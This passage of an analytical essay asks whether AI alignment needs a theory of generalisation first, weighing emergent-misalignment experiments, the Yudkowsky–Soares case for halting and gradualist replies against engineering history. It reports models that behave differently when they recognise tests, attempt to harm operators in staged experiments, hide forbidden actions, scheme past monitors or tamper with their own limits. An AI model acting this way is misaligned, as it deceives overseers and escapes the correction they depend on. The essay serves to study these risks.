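| Four harmless recipes for every poisoned fish recipe (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea |
| One part good conversation to nine parts insecure code (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 25.0% with a coding format |
| 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% with a coding format |
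| Users request the insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% with a note about a class |

Good data confined the misalignment to certain contexts, as the Bayesian sketch suggests it should. Training on good conversations afterwards worked best, but a model that passed the standard test after this training was still occasionally malicious.

Inoculation introduced its own triggers for the behaviour it was meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to the 90 facts about Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question had the distinctive format. Of ten inoculated models, seven did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100% among the nine models in which inoculation had worked. With the instruction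 "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across copies that differed only in their random seed. A different inoculating instruction suppressed the Hitler persona in every copy, and only very similar wording brought it back.

Anthropic's training differs from these experiments because its models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning. Both differences seem to help. In one test where the inoculating instruction was repeated, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. For another model, learning from its own answers did not substantially help.

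Researchers also disagree about whether developers can avoid emergent misalignment by ending fine-tuning early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that in most cases this prevented it and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues tracked one model as it learned to write insecure code, and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple fix.

### Prediction or catching up

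Some results from 2026 come closer to prediction. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in models before fine-tuning. The researchers used it to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to different questions would be. Dubiński and colleagues found that conditional misalignment was stronger when the model would have been unlikely to write the training answers itself, and a developer can calculate that likelihood in advance. These methods could help a developer compare data sets or choose test questions. But the researchers developed them on data already known to cause trouble, and the methods would not have led anyone in 2024 to suspect that a model trained on bad code might praise Hitler.

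The history also supports a more optimistic reading. The first report appeared in February 2025. By June, OpenAI had found internal features that helped explain the effect and reversed it with further training. By October, two groups had published inoculation prompting, and in November Anthropic reported that it worked in realistic training. None of this work needed a general theory of generalisation. The experiments were also fairly cheap, and the worst behaviour appeared in models that researchers had built to study.

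But these experiments only studied failures that somebody had already noticed. The original team had reported that models stayed aligned when they were trained on requests for insecure code to use as teaching examples. More than a year passed before Dubiński and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, showed that a note about a class was enough to make some of those models misbehave. Evans recommends testing models in a much wider range of situations. He would prefer to detect misalignment by looking inside the network, but thinks the methods don't yet work well enough.

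## The argument that theory must come first

Testing models in a wider range of situations, as Evans recommends, reveals a failure only if testers can create the conditions that bring it out. The case for putting theory first starts from the worry that they cannot do this for the failures that matter most. It has five premises:

1. Training data leave a model's behaviour underspecified.
2. Tests cover only the conditions that testers can create.
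3. More capable systems will act in conditions that differ from any test.
4. Some failures in those conditions will be impossible to undo.
5. Only an understanding of how training shapes generalisation can justify confidence in how a system will behave there.

The conclusion is that capability growth should wait until that understanding exists. The premises alone support only the claim about reliability. Concluding that growth should wait also requires showing that the danger outweighs the drawbacks of delay. Two works from 2025 make the fullest case, but only one includes a call to stop.

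### Programming a model through its data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most alignment techniques work by changing what a model learns from. For example, developers write model answers for it to imitate, or train it to produce the kind of answers people prefer. The data shape the loss surface, the surface steers training, training builds structure inside the network, and that structure determines behaviour. Developers choose the data and observe the behaviour, but they understand little of what happens in between. A chemical engineer also controls a process through its ingredients and conditions but knows what the product will be, whereas an AI developer can predict the loss and has to find out the rest after training. For advanced systems, the researchers see "no current basis for confidence" that alignment will succeed.

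Some proponents suspect that the structures behind good behaviour are more fragile than those behind skill. A little further fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, which suggests that safety training changes the model only superficially. If skill survives a change of conditions and good behaviour doesn't, the result is a competent system that does the wrong things. They also describe a "Queen's dilemma", in which a system might learn from its data that people make worse decisions than it does, and gradually work around their judgement while still formally consulting them. A test for disobedience would miss this, because no single act would look disobedient.

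One objection is that developers have built today's models with almost no theory of generalisation, so experience may be enough to align future ones too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that experience is a good guide only in conditions close to those in which people gained it, and that advanced AI may push the world far from those conditions. They support this with the histories of steam engines and nuclear reactors, so their reply depends on how well those cases compare with AI.

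A second objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand, in which case guardrails and policy would be a better use of effort. The researchers answer that sparse autoencoders had already found rich structure in large models, and that astronomers learned how stars work without visiting one. Ten months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as a goal, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which weakens the first point. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach. If so, that understanding could still be necessary, but their argument would become a reason never to build the most dangerous systems, rather than a reason to wait for theory.

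The paper itself ends with a research programme and does not call for a halt. Researchers would first learn to identify the structure inside models, then to shape it deliberately through the data. The programme would also have to cover agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the model in turn shapes its data because its actions affect what it sees next.

### An alchemy, not a science

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, call for a halt to the development of more capable AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods and understanding. The chapter on AI companies' safety plans is called *An Alchemy, Not a Science*.

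Yudkowsky and Soares expand on the comparison with alchemy in an online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* In 1100, alchemists had many recipes for turning lead into gold. An alchemist with six recipes had no better chance than an alchemist with one, because all six came from the same mistaken ideas about matter. Physicists can now turn tiny amounts of lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is at the alchemists' stage, because many people measure what models do but nobody can explain which forces drive a model's behaviour or how their balance will shift as the model becomes more capable. In a mature field, they argue, researchers would have rival theories of exactly what changes when an AI gets a little smarter, and would compare them with data.

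Engineering fields usually mature by trial and error. Early submarines crashed, flooded and exploded, and the survivors built better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers cannot do the same, because a superintelligence that went wrong would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that developers cannot hand the problem to an AI either, because people could not tell a correct solution from a flawed one or from a trap.

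Calling everything researchers know about training "alchemy" is too harsh, because theorists can calculate good learning rates for large models and can partly explain subliminal learning. The word better describes what researchers know about the question that matters here, which is how a given set of training examples will change behaviour in untested conditions.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want a different theory from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who hope to make deep learning dependable. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason in principle why people could not build a safe superintelligence with enough understanding, but in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* they call the whole current approach a dead end for alignment. A complete theory of why neural networks generalise might therefore not satisfy them, and might simply prove that nobody should build a superintelligence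 this way.

### What the data and the tests leave open

The evidence for underspecification is strong. Copies of one classifier differed on pixelated photographs, and transformers trained on the same brackets learned either to count them or to check their nesting. Training can also leave a goal underspecified. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the AI still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, running to the end of the level and rarely collecting the coin.

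Ebtekar and colleagues state the problem in its most general form with an invented word, "saferous". A saferous answer is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training but not after release, every safe answer in the training data is also saferous, and it is impossible to tell from the data which kind the developer wanted.

This proves that a bad solution fits the data, but not that training will find one. As the book review points out, a similar argument would show that neural networks can't generalise at all, since almost every complicated curve through a set of points goes wrong between and beyond them. Networks generalise anyway, because training favours some solutions over others. Most saferous rules depend on an arbitrary condition that nothing in training favours. But recent models can already detect the condition "this looks like a test",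 and some of them behave differently when they do.

The premise about tests is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on how much testers can imitate. They can imitate a lot: GPT-5.2 classified nearly all of OpenAI's simulated conversations as real. An AI's first real opportunity to seize power is harder to imitate. Elsewhere in their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing for this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Testers could try to convince an AI that a fake opportunity is real, but they would need to understand what was happening inside the AI to know whether they had succeeded.

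Smaller changes in conditions matter too. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to study agents that receive new tasks after training. It concludes that the link between a task and a safe way of doing it can be inherently more complex than the link between the task and a way that need not be safe. An agent can therefore learn to do unfamiliar tasks without learning to do them safely, and more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not help. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Both results are consistent with the suspicion that good behaviour carries over to new conditions less reliably than skill does.

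### Gradual progress and second chances

Most critics of the book attack the idea of a sharp break between AI that people can test safely and AI that could kill them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that power comes in degrees. Nobody can simply switch Microsoft off, for example, but it cannot take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which the systems can resist control only in some circumstances and developers can find and correct problems. Their evidence is that, from GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them and fixing what went wrong, without a general solution to alignment.

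The three critics, who run the AI company Mechanize, also complain that a theory can't be checked if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the forecast of extinction, but less fair to the premise about underspecification, which implies that present models will sometimes surprise their developers after training on narrow data, as they repeatedly have.

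Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds no good reason to expect a clean break. If there isn't one, Kraus thinks that using each generation of AI to make the next one safer could keep working. But Kraus treats the question as open, and considers even a small chance of extinction arguably too high.

Boaz Barak develops the gradualist reply furthest, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* and the discussion below it. In Barak's version of the story, Bob would start as an intern and rise to junior employee, manager, mayor and provincial governor before anyone made him a dictator. To hide bad intentions throughout, he would have to deceive people perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks this is possible but highly unlikely. If AI does end in disaster, Barak expects people will have "had many shots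 and missed them all". He also expects them to have better AI tools for defence and research at every stage.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that small steps do not remove the gap, because at some point an AI has its first real chance of taking over, and no earlier test can show what it will do then. A commenter on Barak's post replies that a new situation need not differ in any way that matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. They disagree about whether an AI's behaviour will generalise from situations where it cannot take over to ones where it can, as the machine's does in Australia, or fail to, as the farm classifier's does when it is shown a beach. Without a theory of generalisation, both sides rely on intuition.

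Suppose that AI advances gradually, and that a developer's alignment methods carry over from each generation to the next with a probability of 99%. As long as failures can be repaired, each one takes time and money to fix. Once a failure would be permanent, 20 such generations carry about an 18% chance of at least one. Smaller steps should make failure at each step less likely, but they also mean more steps. Nobody can currently estimate the real probability.

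Barak accepts that some failures would be permanent, and that the damage could extend to human extinction if models were deeply embedded in a country's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once. But Barak disputes that such a failure could happen without smaller, visible failures before it.

### Warnings that people misread

Earlier failures help only if people notice them, interpret them correctly and act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people without a theory can't do this, and their example is the submersible *Titan*, which took tourists to see the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them when people said the hull would fail. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that it could then fail within milliseconds,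 too fast for monitoring to help. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After a few more successful deep dives, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the company had measurements but no theory of which measurements meant danger. That is true, but Lochridge and outside experts judged the project unsafe without such a theory. Lochridge refused to authorise crewed tests until somebody had scanned the hull for flaws, and such ordinary caution might have saved the passengers. The case is better evidence that a company shouldn't rely on readings it can't interpret than that it needs a mature science of its materials. Even so, the cautious response to readings nobody can interpret is to stop diving,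 which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want for AI.

Warning signs from AI are often harder to interpret than strain gauge readings. In staged experiments, researchers have induced models to try to kill their operators. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody can tell how much of this behaviour is strategic and how much is the model playing an AI in a story. They expect developers to dismiss such signs, often correctly, until they wrongly dismiss one.

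Developers can also remove a warning without removing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's tests partly because it could recognise them as tests, and several remedies for emergent misalignment left some misalignment that the standard questions could not detect.

One commenter on Barak's post makes the worry more precise by supposing that every scheming AI above some capability level X can hide reliably, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work at Y. The schemers they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that hid badly. Between X and Y, researchers would see no sign of scheming. Barak doubts that models would wait patiently for their successors' sake, and expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually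 and appear early.

The record so far supports Barak's view that warnings will come. Models have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, long before any of them could take over a country. There is less reason to expect that people will interpret the warnings well, because researchers took a long time to notice what those remedies had missed.

### Which theory would be enough?

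The last premise is the most demanding, because "understanding" could mean several things and most of them would not help.

A theory that accurately predicted only average loss would not show which model is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving slightly better than model B does, but when there is a rare hazard ahead, it gives equal probability to hitting it and to steering round it. If hazards occur in one moment out of 100,000, this error adds only about 0.000007 to model A's average loss. An advantage over model B of just 0.001 in ordinary traffic would be more than a hundred times larger. Choosing the model with the lower average loss would therefore mean choosing the one that crashes, even if the theory predicted both losses perfectly.

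Their remedy is to replace the single average with many separate requirements. Each requirement, t, has its own loss ℓ_t, its own distribution of situations and its own limit, τ_t. Developers then try to minimise the share of requirements that a model f breaks:

P_t( E[ℓ_t(f, x)] > τ_t )

Better lane-keeping can no longer make up for hitting hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove that developers can check a finished model against requirements it was not trained on. Suppose the developers draw 600 requirements at random and test the model on 139 fresh situations for each, or 83,400 in all. A model that breaks more than 1% of all requirements by more than five percentage points has at most a 5% chance of passing all 600 tests.

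This is the most direct attempt yet to treat alignment as a problem in learning theory, and the guarantee is useful. But it holds only for the population of requirements that the developers chose. If nobody thought to include requests from an impostor, passing is no evidence that the model will handle them correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a faithful population and when a model trained on some requirements will satisfy others.

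Other guarantees have the same limit, because they assume that the distribution stays the same. When it changes, the most that the tested failure rate can guarantee is

R_use ≤ W · R_test

where W is the largest factor by which any input is more common in use than in the tests. If a model fails 3 times in 10,000 under test, and the inputs that cause the failures are 1,000 times as common in use, it could fail 30% of the time. For an input that never occurs in the tests, W is infinite and the guarantee disappears. An AI's first real chance to seize power is such an input.

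A useful theory would therefore have to connect the training data to the rule that the model learns, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose, but it might not have to do so before training begins. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between predicting the outcome of a training run from its early stages, intervening when a run goes wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired properties. Predicting a bad outcome early would be enough for a developer who was willing to abandon the run. But Biderman and colleagues note that such prediction is routine only for the loss, not yet for safety-relevant behaviour.

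The word "only" in the last premise is also too strong. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers must ensure that an AI rejects catastrophic options without being able to test this directly. But the tools he lists are studying how AIs behave and what happens inside them, and neither has to include a theory of training. A complete explanation of how a trained network works would serve as well. A weaker premise still holds, that confidence about how a system will behave in untested conditions requires some account of why it behaves as it does. For large models, no one has either a theory of training that provides this or a complete explanation of the trained network.

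### What a sufficient theory would predict

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, show how limited current forecasts of generalisation are. They trained three models to show more of one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured the effect on the other traits. The average side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended effect. For the trained trait, this mostly supports Barnett and colleagues' view that developers largely get what they train for. But fine-tuning on 50 examples of cooperation also made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would predict.

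Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting such side effects. A rank correlation of 1 means a forecast put the side effects in the right order, and 0 means it was no help in ordering them.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
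| The best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |

The two best methods are experiments, not theories, and they give the order of the side effects without the rate of any particular act.

Suppose an electricity company wants a more cooperative agent to help run its network, and plans to use the same kind of training. The 50 training examples fit the rule "help the group reach its goals" and also the rule "go along with whoever is asking". Then an intruder in the company's messaging system poses as an engineer and asks the agent to cut off a hospital's power. The company can't test how the agent would respond on the real network, and the agent may recognise a simulation.

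A sufficient theory would have to use the examples, the original model and the training method to predict which rule the agent will learn. It would also have to give an upper limit on how often the agent would obey the intruder. The limit need not be exact. If the company can accept one such failure in a million requests, a dependable limit of one in ten million is good enough. If the limit is one in ten thousand, the company could add examples in which a cooperative colleague refuses an improper request, and recalculate the limit before training the agent.

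The company would also need a reason to trust the limit. Theorists could publish limits for thousands of harmless side effects before anyone trained the models, and then count how often the real rates exceeded them. If 3,000 independent forecasts all held, they could rule out a failure rate above about one in a thousand with 95% confidence. But those forecasts would all concern models and situations that people could safely test. To justify relying on the theory for the hospital, or for a much more capable agent, theorists would have to explain why the relation between data and behaviour would stay the same in those cases.

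## What the history of engineering shows

Engineers have often trusted lives to machines that nobody could fully explain, and both sides of the dispute over AI appeal to that history. The best-known exchange began in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, where Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won an award for an old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), meaning that researchers relied on tricks that worked but that nobody understood.

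Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions such as the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer have "almost always preceded" the theory that explains them. Theorists prefer simple problems, he wrote, and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He also thought that insisting on theory had done harm, because researchers had neglected working neural networks for over ten years when nobody could prove that training would converge on a solution. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post, answers that people who want to map unfamiliar ground can sensibly start where they can see.

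But Rahimi had not asked for much theory. He wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would teach newcomers what the best engineers knew by intuition, and he agreed that alchemical methods were important. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht wrote that rigour mainly meant better experiments, and that they were not asking the field to slow down.

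So neither side defended the waiting claim. Rahimi came closer to the reliability claim, arguing that AI had become too important to society for slapdash methods, according to the news report *Google AI Expert*. LeCun's list is good evidence against a strong form of the capability claim, because it shows that people can build things before they understand them. It does not show how dependable those things were, or what made them more dependable.

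### Boilers that burst

The steam engine fits LeCun's pattern well. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics 126 years later. By then, people were already dying in boiler explosions. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions on American steamboats killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

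Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The main engine drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. The water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Crews knew that low water and explosions went together, but they didn't know why.

In 1830, an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study boiler explosions. Between 1831 and 1836, its researchers ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular idea that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that injecting water into overheated steam lowered the pressure, although many people believed it caused explosions. The researchers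 completed these simple experiments, the kind Rahimi wanted, before anyone had stated the laws of thermodynamics in their modern form.

Congress passed a safety law in 1838, after another explosion killed 151 people. It required inspections but set no standard for them, and Langlois and colleagues find no sign that it helped. A stronger law in 1852 required inspectors to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. The table covers steamboats on the western rivers. Its explosion counts are calculated from the published rates and traffic.

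| Year | Million person-miles travelled | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 80 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 24 |
| 1851 | 1,792 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 7.9 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 2.2 |

The rate had fallen by about 90% before the 1852 law. Langlois and colleagues attribute much of this drop to small improvements by boilermakers and mechanics, such as a separate pump that kept working at the dock. They estimate that without the law, the rate in 1853 would have been 9.5 instead of 2.2. But they suggest that the research the government funded and published may have done more for safety than its rules.

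The pressure test worked without a theory of steam. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

A typical boiler was 42 inches across, with iron a quarter of an inch thick. At the legal maximum of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron was 9,240 pounds per square inch, and under test it was 13,860. An inspector didn't need to know the formula for stress, because more pressure always means more stress. A boiler that had just survived the test was therefore very likely to survive ordinary use, at least until it corroded or somebody let the water run low.

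### Wings that lifted too little

Orville and Wilbur Wright designed their early gliders with a formula:

lift = k × S × V² × C

S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The brothers took C from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. The constant k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, came from 18th-century work on windmills, and its accepted value was 0.005.

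The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they expected, according to NASA. From their own flights, they worked out that the air-pressure coefficient k should be about 0.0033. This cut the predicted lift by a third, but the glider still produced only half the corrected figure. They suspected Lilienthal's tables and built a wind tunnel to check them. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes how they tried some 200 wing shapes and then formally tested 38 of them at 45 angles each. To their surprise, the tables were largely right. One remaining mistake was applying figures for Lilienthal's wing to wings of different proportions, a form of distribution shift.

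Leonhard Euler published equations for airflow in the 1750s that could in principle be used to calculate lift, but nobody could solve them. Theoretical analysis therefore "played no role" in the Wright brothers' powered flight of 1903, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Theories of Flight*. Ludwig Prandtl explained the main causes of drag in 1904, and a workable theory of lift followed in 1906.

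The Wrights' corrected formula was an empirical rule, like a scaling law, and it worked only under certain conditions. Air gets thinner with height, so the formula's coefficient, k, has a different value at each altitude. NASA points out that the early Wright aircraft could not climb high enough for this to matter.

As aircraft became faster and more expensive, theory increasingly came first. Engineers could calculate the lift and drag of a supersonic wing in the 1920s, two decades before anyone flew faster than sound. In the 1980s, the United States began to develop an aircraft that would fly into orbit using engines that breathe air. By the early 1990s, the effort was clearly premature. Engineers had used a computer to predict how air would behave during a crucial part of the flight, but nobody had the facilities to check the prediction, and a small error would have kept the aircraft from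 reaching orbit. The project would have cost over $10 billion, so NASA turned to a small test aircraft to check the calculation. Engineers did wait for knowledge in this case, but only for the answer to one question, and the rest of aviation carried on.

### The cable that came after its theory

The first Atlantic telegraph cable departs from LeCun's pattern, because the relevant theory existed before the cable did. Pulses of current became delayed and blurred in long underwater cables, so operators had to send slowly to keep messages readable. In May 1855 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published a theory of this effect, which Hunt (1996), in *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse*, explains. The delay depends on the cable's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance, or capacity to store charge. Both increase with length, L, so if r and c are the values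 for one mile,

delay ∝ (rL) × (cL) = rcL²

A cable across the Atlantic would be about six times as long as the Black Sea cable, which was already slow. If it were no thicker, its delay would be about 36 times as great.

Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, called this law "a fiction of the schools" and offered measurements as evidence against it. The second column of the table gives his results, as reported in Hunt's *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (2020). The other columns show two extrapolations from his shortest measurement.

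| Length of wire | Measured delay | If delay grows with length | If delay grows with length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 miles | 0.08 s | 0.08 s | 0.08 s |
| 498 miles | 0.79 s | 0.48 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,020 miles | 1.42 s | 0.98 s | 12.1 s |

The measurements seem to refute Thomson. He replied that the simple square law held only for certain ways of sending and detecting a signal, and that his full theory agreed with Whitehouse's results. Whitehouse had also found that sending a current through three wires at once did not reduce the delay, and concluded that a thicker wire would not help. But three separately insulated wires have a third of the resistance of one wire and three times the capacitance, so the product of the two stays the same. Doubling the thickness of both the wire and its insulation instead cuts the resistance to a quarter and leaves the capacitance unchanged.

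Whitehouse measured carefully but drew the wrong conclusion because he didn't know which differences between his experiment and a real cable mattered. Among these cases, this is the best support for the view that data without theory can mislead. But Thomson made mistakes too. He had blamed the slowness of the Black Sea cable on its length, when the main cause was probably badly adjusted instruments, and he later admitted that his first forecast for the Atlantic cable had been too gloomy.

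The Atlantic Telegraph Company made Whitehouse its electrician but left the choice of cable to three directors. None of them was an expert in cable design, and they took ten days to choose a thin cable. Whitehouse later said that when he asked for three months of tests, Cyrus Field, the project's main promoter, answered "Pooh, nonsense". Ships finished laying the cable on 5 August 1858, and it failed within about a month.

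The cable failed because its insulation broke down. Thomson's theory explained slow signals, so the company's failure to heed it does not explain the breakdown. The sun had melted some of the insulation while the cable was in storage. Whitehouse then sent pulses of probably thousands of volts through it, and Hunt concludes that these most likely made existing faults worse.

Other cables failed too. By April 1861, companies had laid 11,364 miles of underwater cable, and little more than 3,000 miles still worked. That year an official inquiry blamed the failures on causes that "might have been guarded against had adequate preliminary investigation been made", according to PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry*. It mainly recommended standard materials and precise measurement. Thomson had already found that samples of supposedly pure copper differed almost twofold in conductivity. Testing the wire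 added only £2 to a price of £40 a mile. The next Atlantic cables had a much thicker core, as Thomson had recommended on the basis of his theory, and one of them succeeded in 1866. *Redeeming Failure* (Hunt, 2020) gives much of the credit to the new emphasis on measurement.

### Medicines and reactors

LeCun's list leaves out medicines, which would have helped his case. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971. Regulators do not require a known mechanism. They rely on trials that randomly assign patients to the medicine or a comparison treatment, so any large difference in results is probably due to the medicine.

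The worst failure of this approach came from a gap in the tests. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women, although nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy. It damaged the limbs and organs of more than 10,000 babies before its makers withdrew it. The United States responded in 1962 by requiring better trials, but not an explanation of how each drug works. In 1998 American regulators approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it harms embryos until 2010, but knowing that it was dangerous in pregnancy was enough to use it fairly safely before then.

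Nuclear reactors are the clearest case of theory coming first. Nobody was likely to discover a controlled chain reaction by tinkering, because it takes tonnes of uranium and very pure graphite in the right arrangement. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942.

In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Before building the first reactor, Fermi's team built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction, and used them to predict how large a pile had to be. That reactor reached a k of about 1.0006. If every neutron had appeared immediately, each generation of fissions would have lasted about a thousandth of a second, and the power would have doubled every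 1.2 seconds. But about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, after 13 seconds on average. They lengthen the average generation to about 0.086 seconds and the doubling time to about 100 seconds, which gives operators time to react. Physicists had discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939, so Fermi knew in advance that he could control the reactor.

The theory still missed an important effect. In September 1944, the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, lost power within hours because one of its waste products, xenon-135, was absorbing neutrons. The engineers had built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' calculations called for, and they got the reactor working by filling the extra channels.

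### When it was tolerable to build first

In these cases, building before understanding worked best when failures were local and easy to see, operating conditions changed little, and engineers could add a safety margin. AI only partly meets each of these three conditions.

When a steamboat's boiler burst, it killed people nearby but did not burst the boilers on other boats, and the failure was obvious at once. The failed telegraph cable cost investors their money. Thalidomide did more damage, partly because companies sold it in dozens of countries and the harm appeared only months after a woman took it. Most failures of today's AI are local, such as a wrong answer to one user. But a company runs many copies of the same model, so every copy has the same defects, as with a medicine. Some defects are also hard to see, such as misalignment that appears only when a question resembles the training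 data. Boaz Barak and his critics disagree about whether more dangerous failures would give visible warnings first.

Stable conditions are harder to claim for AI. Steam behaves the same way every year, and patients who take an approved drug have much the same bodies as the patients in the trial. An image classifier in a factory may work in similarly stable conditions, but a general-purpose agent gets new tasks and new tools, and its developer replaces the underlying model every few months. An agent may also recognise when it is being tested, which a boiler can't do.

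Developers can add margins outside a model by limiting what it may do. Similarly, the 1852 law required a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. An AI agent might tamper with its own limits, though, and some models have already broken into computer systems they were not supposed to touch. Adding margins inside the model is harder. The pressure test worked because higher pressure is always more demanding, but no one knows of a similar scale for a language model. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that a model can pass three versions of an easy question and fail the fourth.

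### A steam engine with only one try

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, once drew a graph of how difficult it might be to align superintelligent AI, and put the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, thinks that if developers only have to train away problems that are easy to detect, they are "very much up to that challenge".

The blog post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that alignment would still be too hard if the first serious failure were final. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, after others had spent decades improving steam pumps. Pumps don't need brakes, so Cugnot fitted none, and he is said to have driven into a wall. The post asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake would kill them. A developer's alignment methods might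 likewise fail on a much more powerful model because of a flaw that could have been fixed on a second attempt.

Several commenters object that this changes the meaning of the comparison. They argue that Olah and Hubinger consider a problem as easy as the steam engine if developers can solve it by trial and error, so a problem that allows only one try is harder by definition. Another objection, gradualist like Barak's, is that the possibility of a new kind of failure at any step does not make one likely.

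Both objections are fair, and the second means that the post does not establish its conclusion that people would "likely" die. But the post is right that engineers needed repeated attempts to make steam power safe. Thousands of people died while engineers learned, and the survivors could use the lessons. The history of steam is therefore no reassurance about a technology whose first serious failure might be permanent, and we cannot tell from history whether AI is such a technology.

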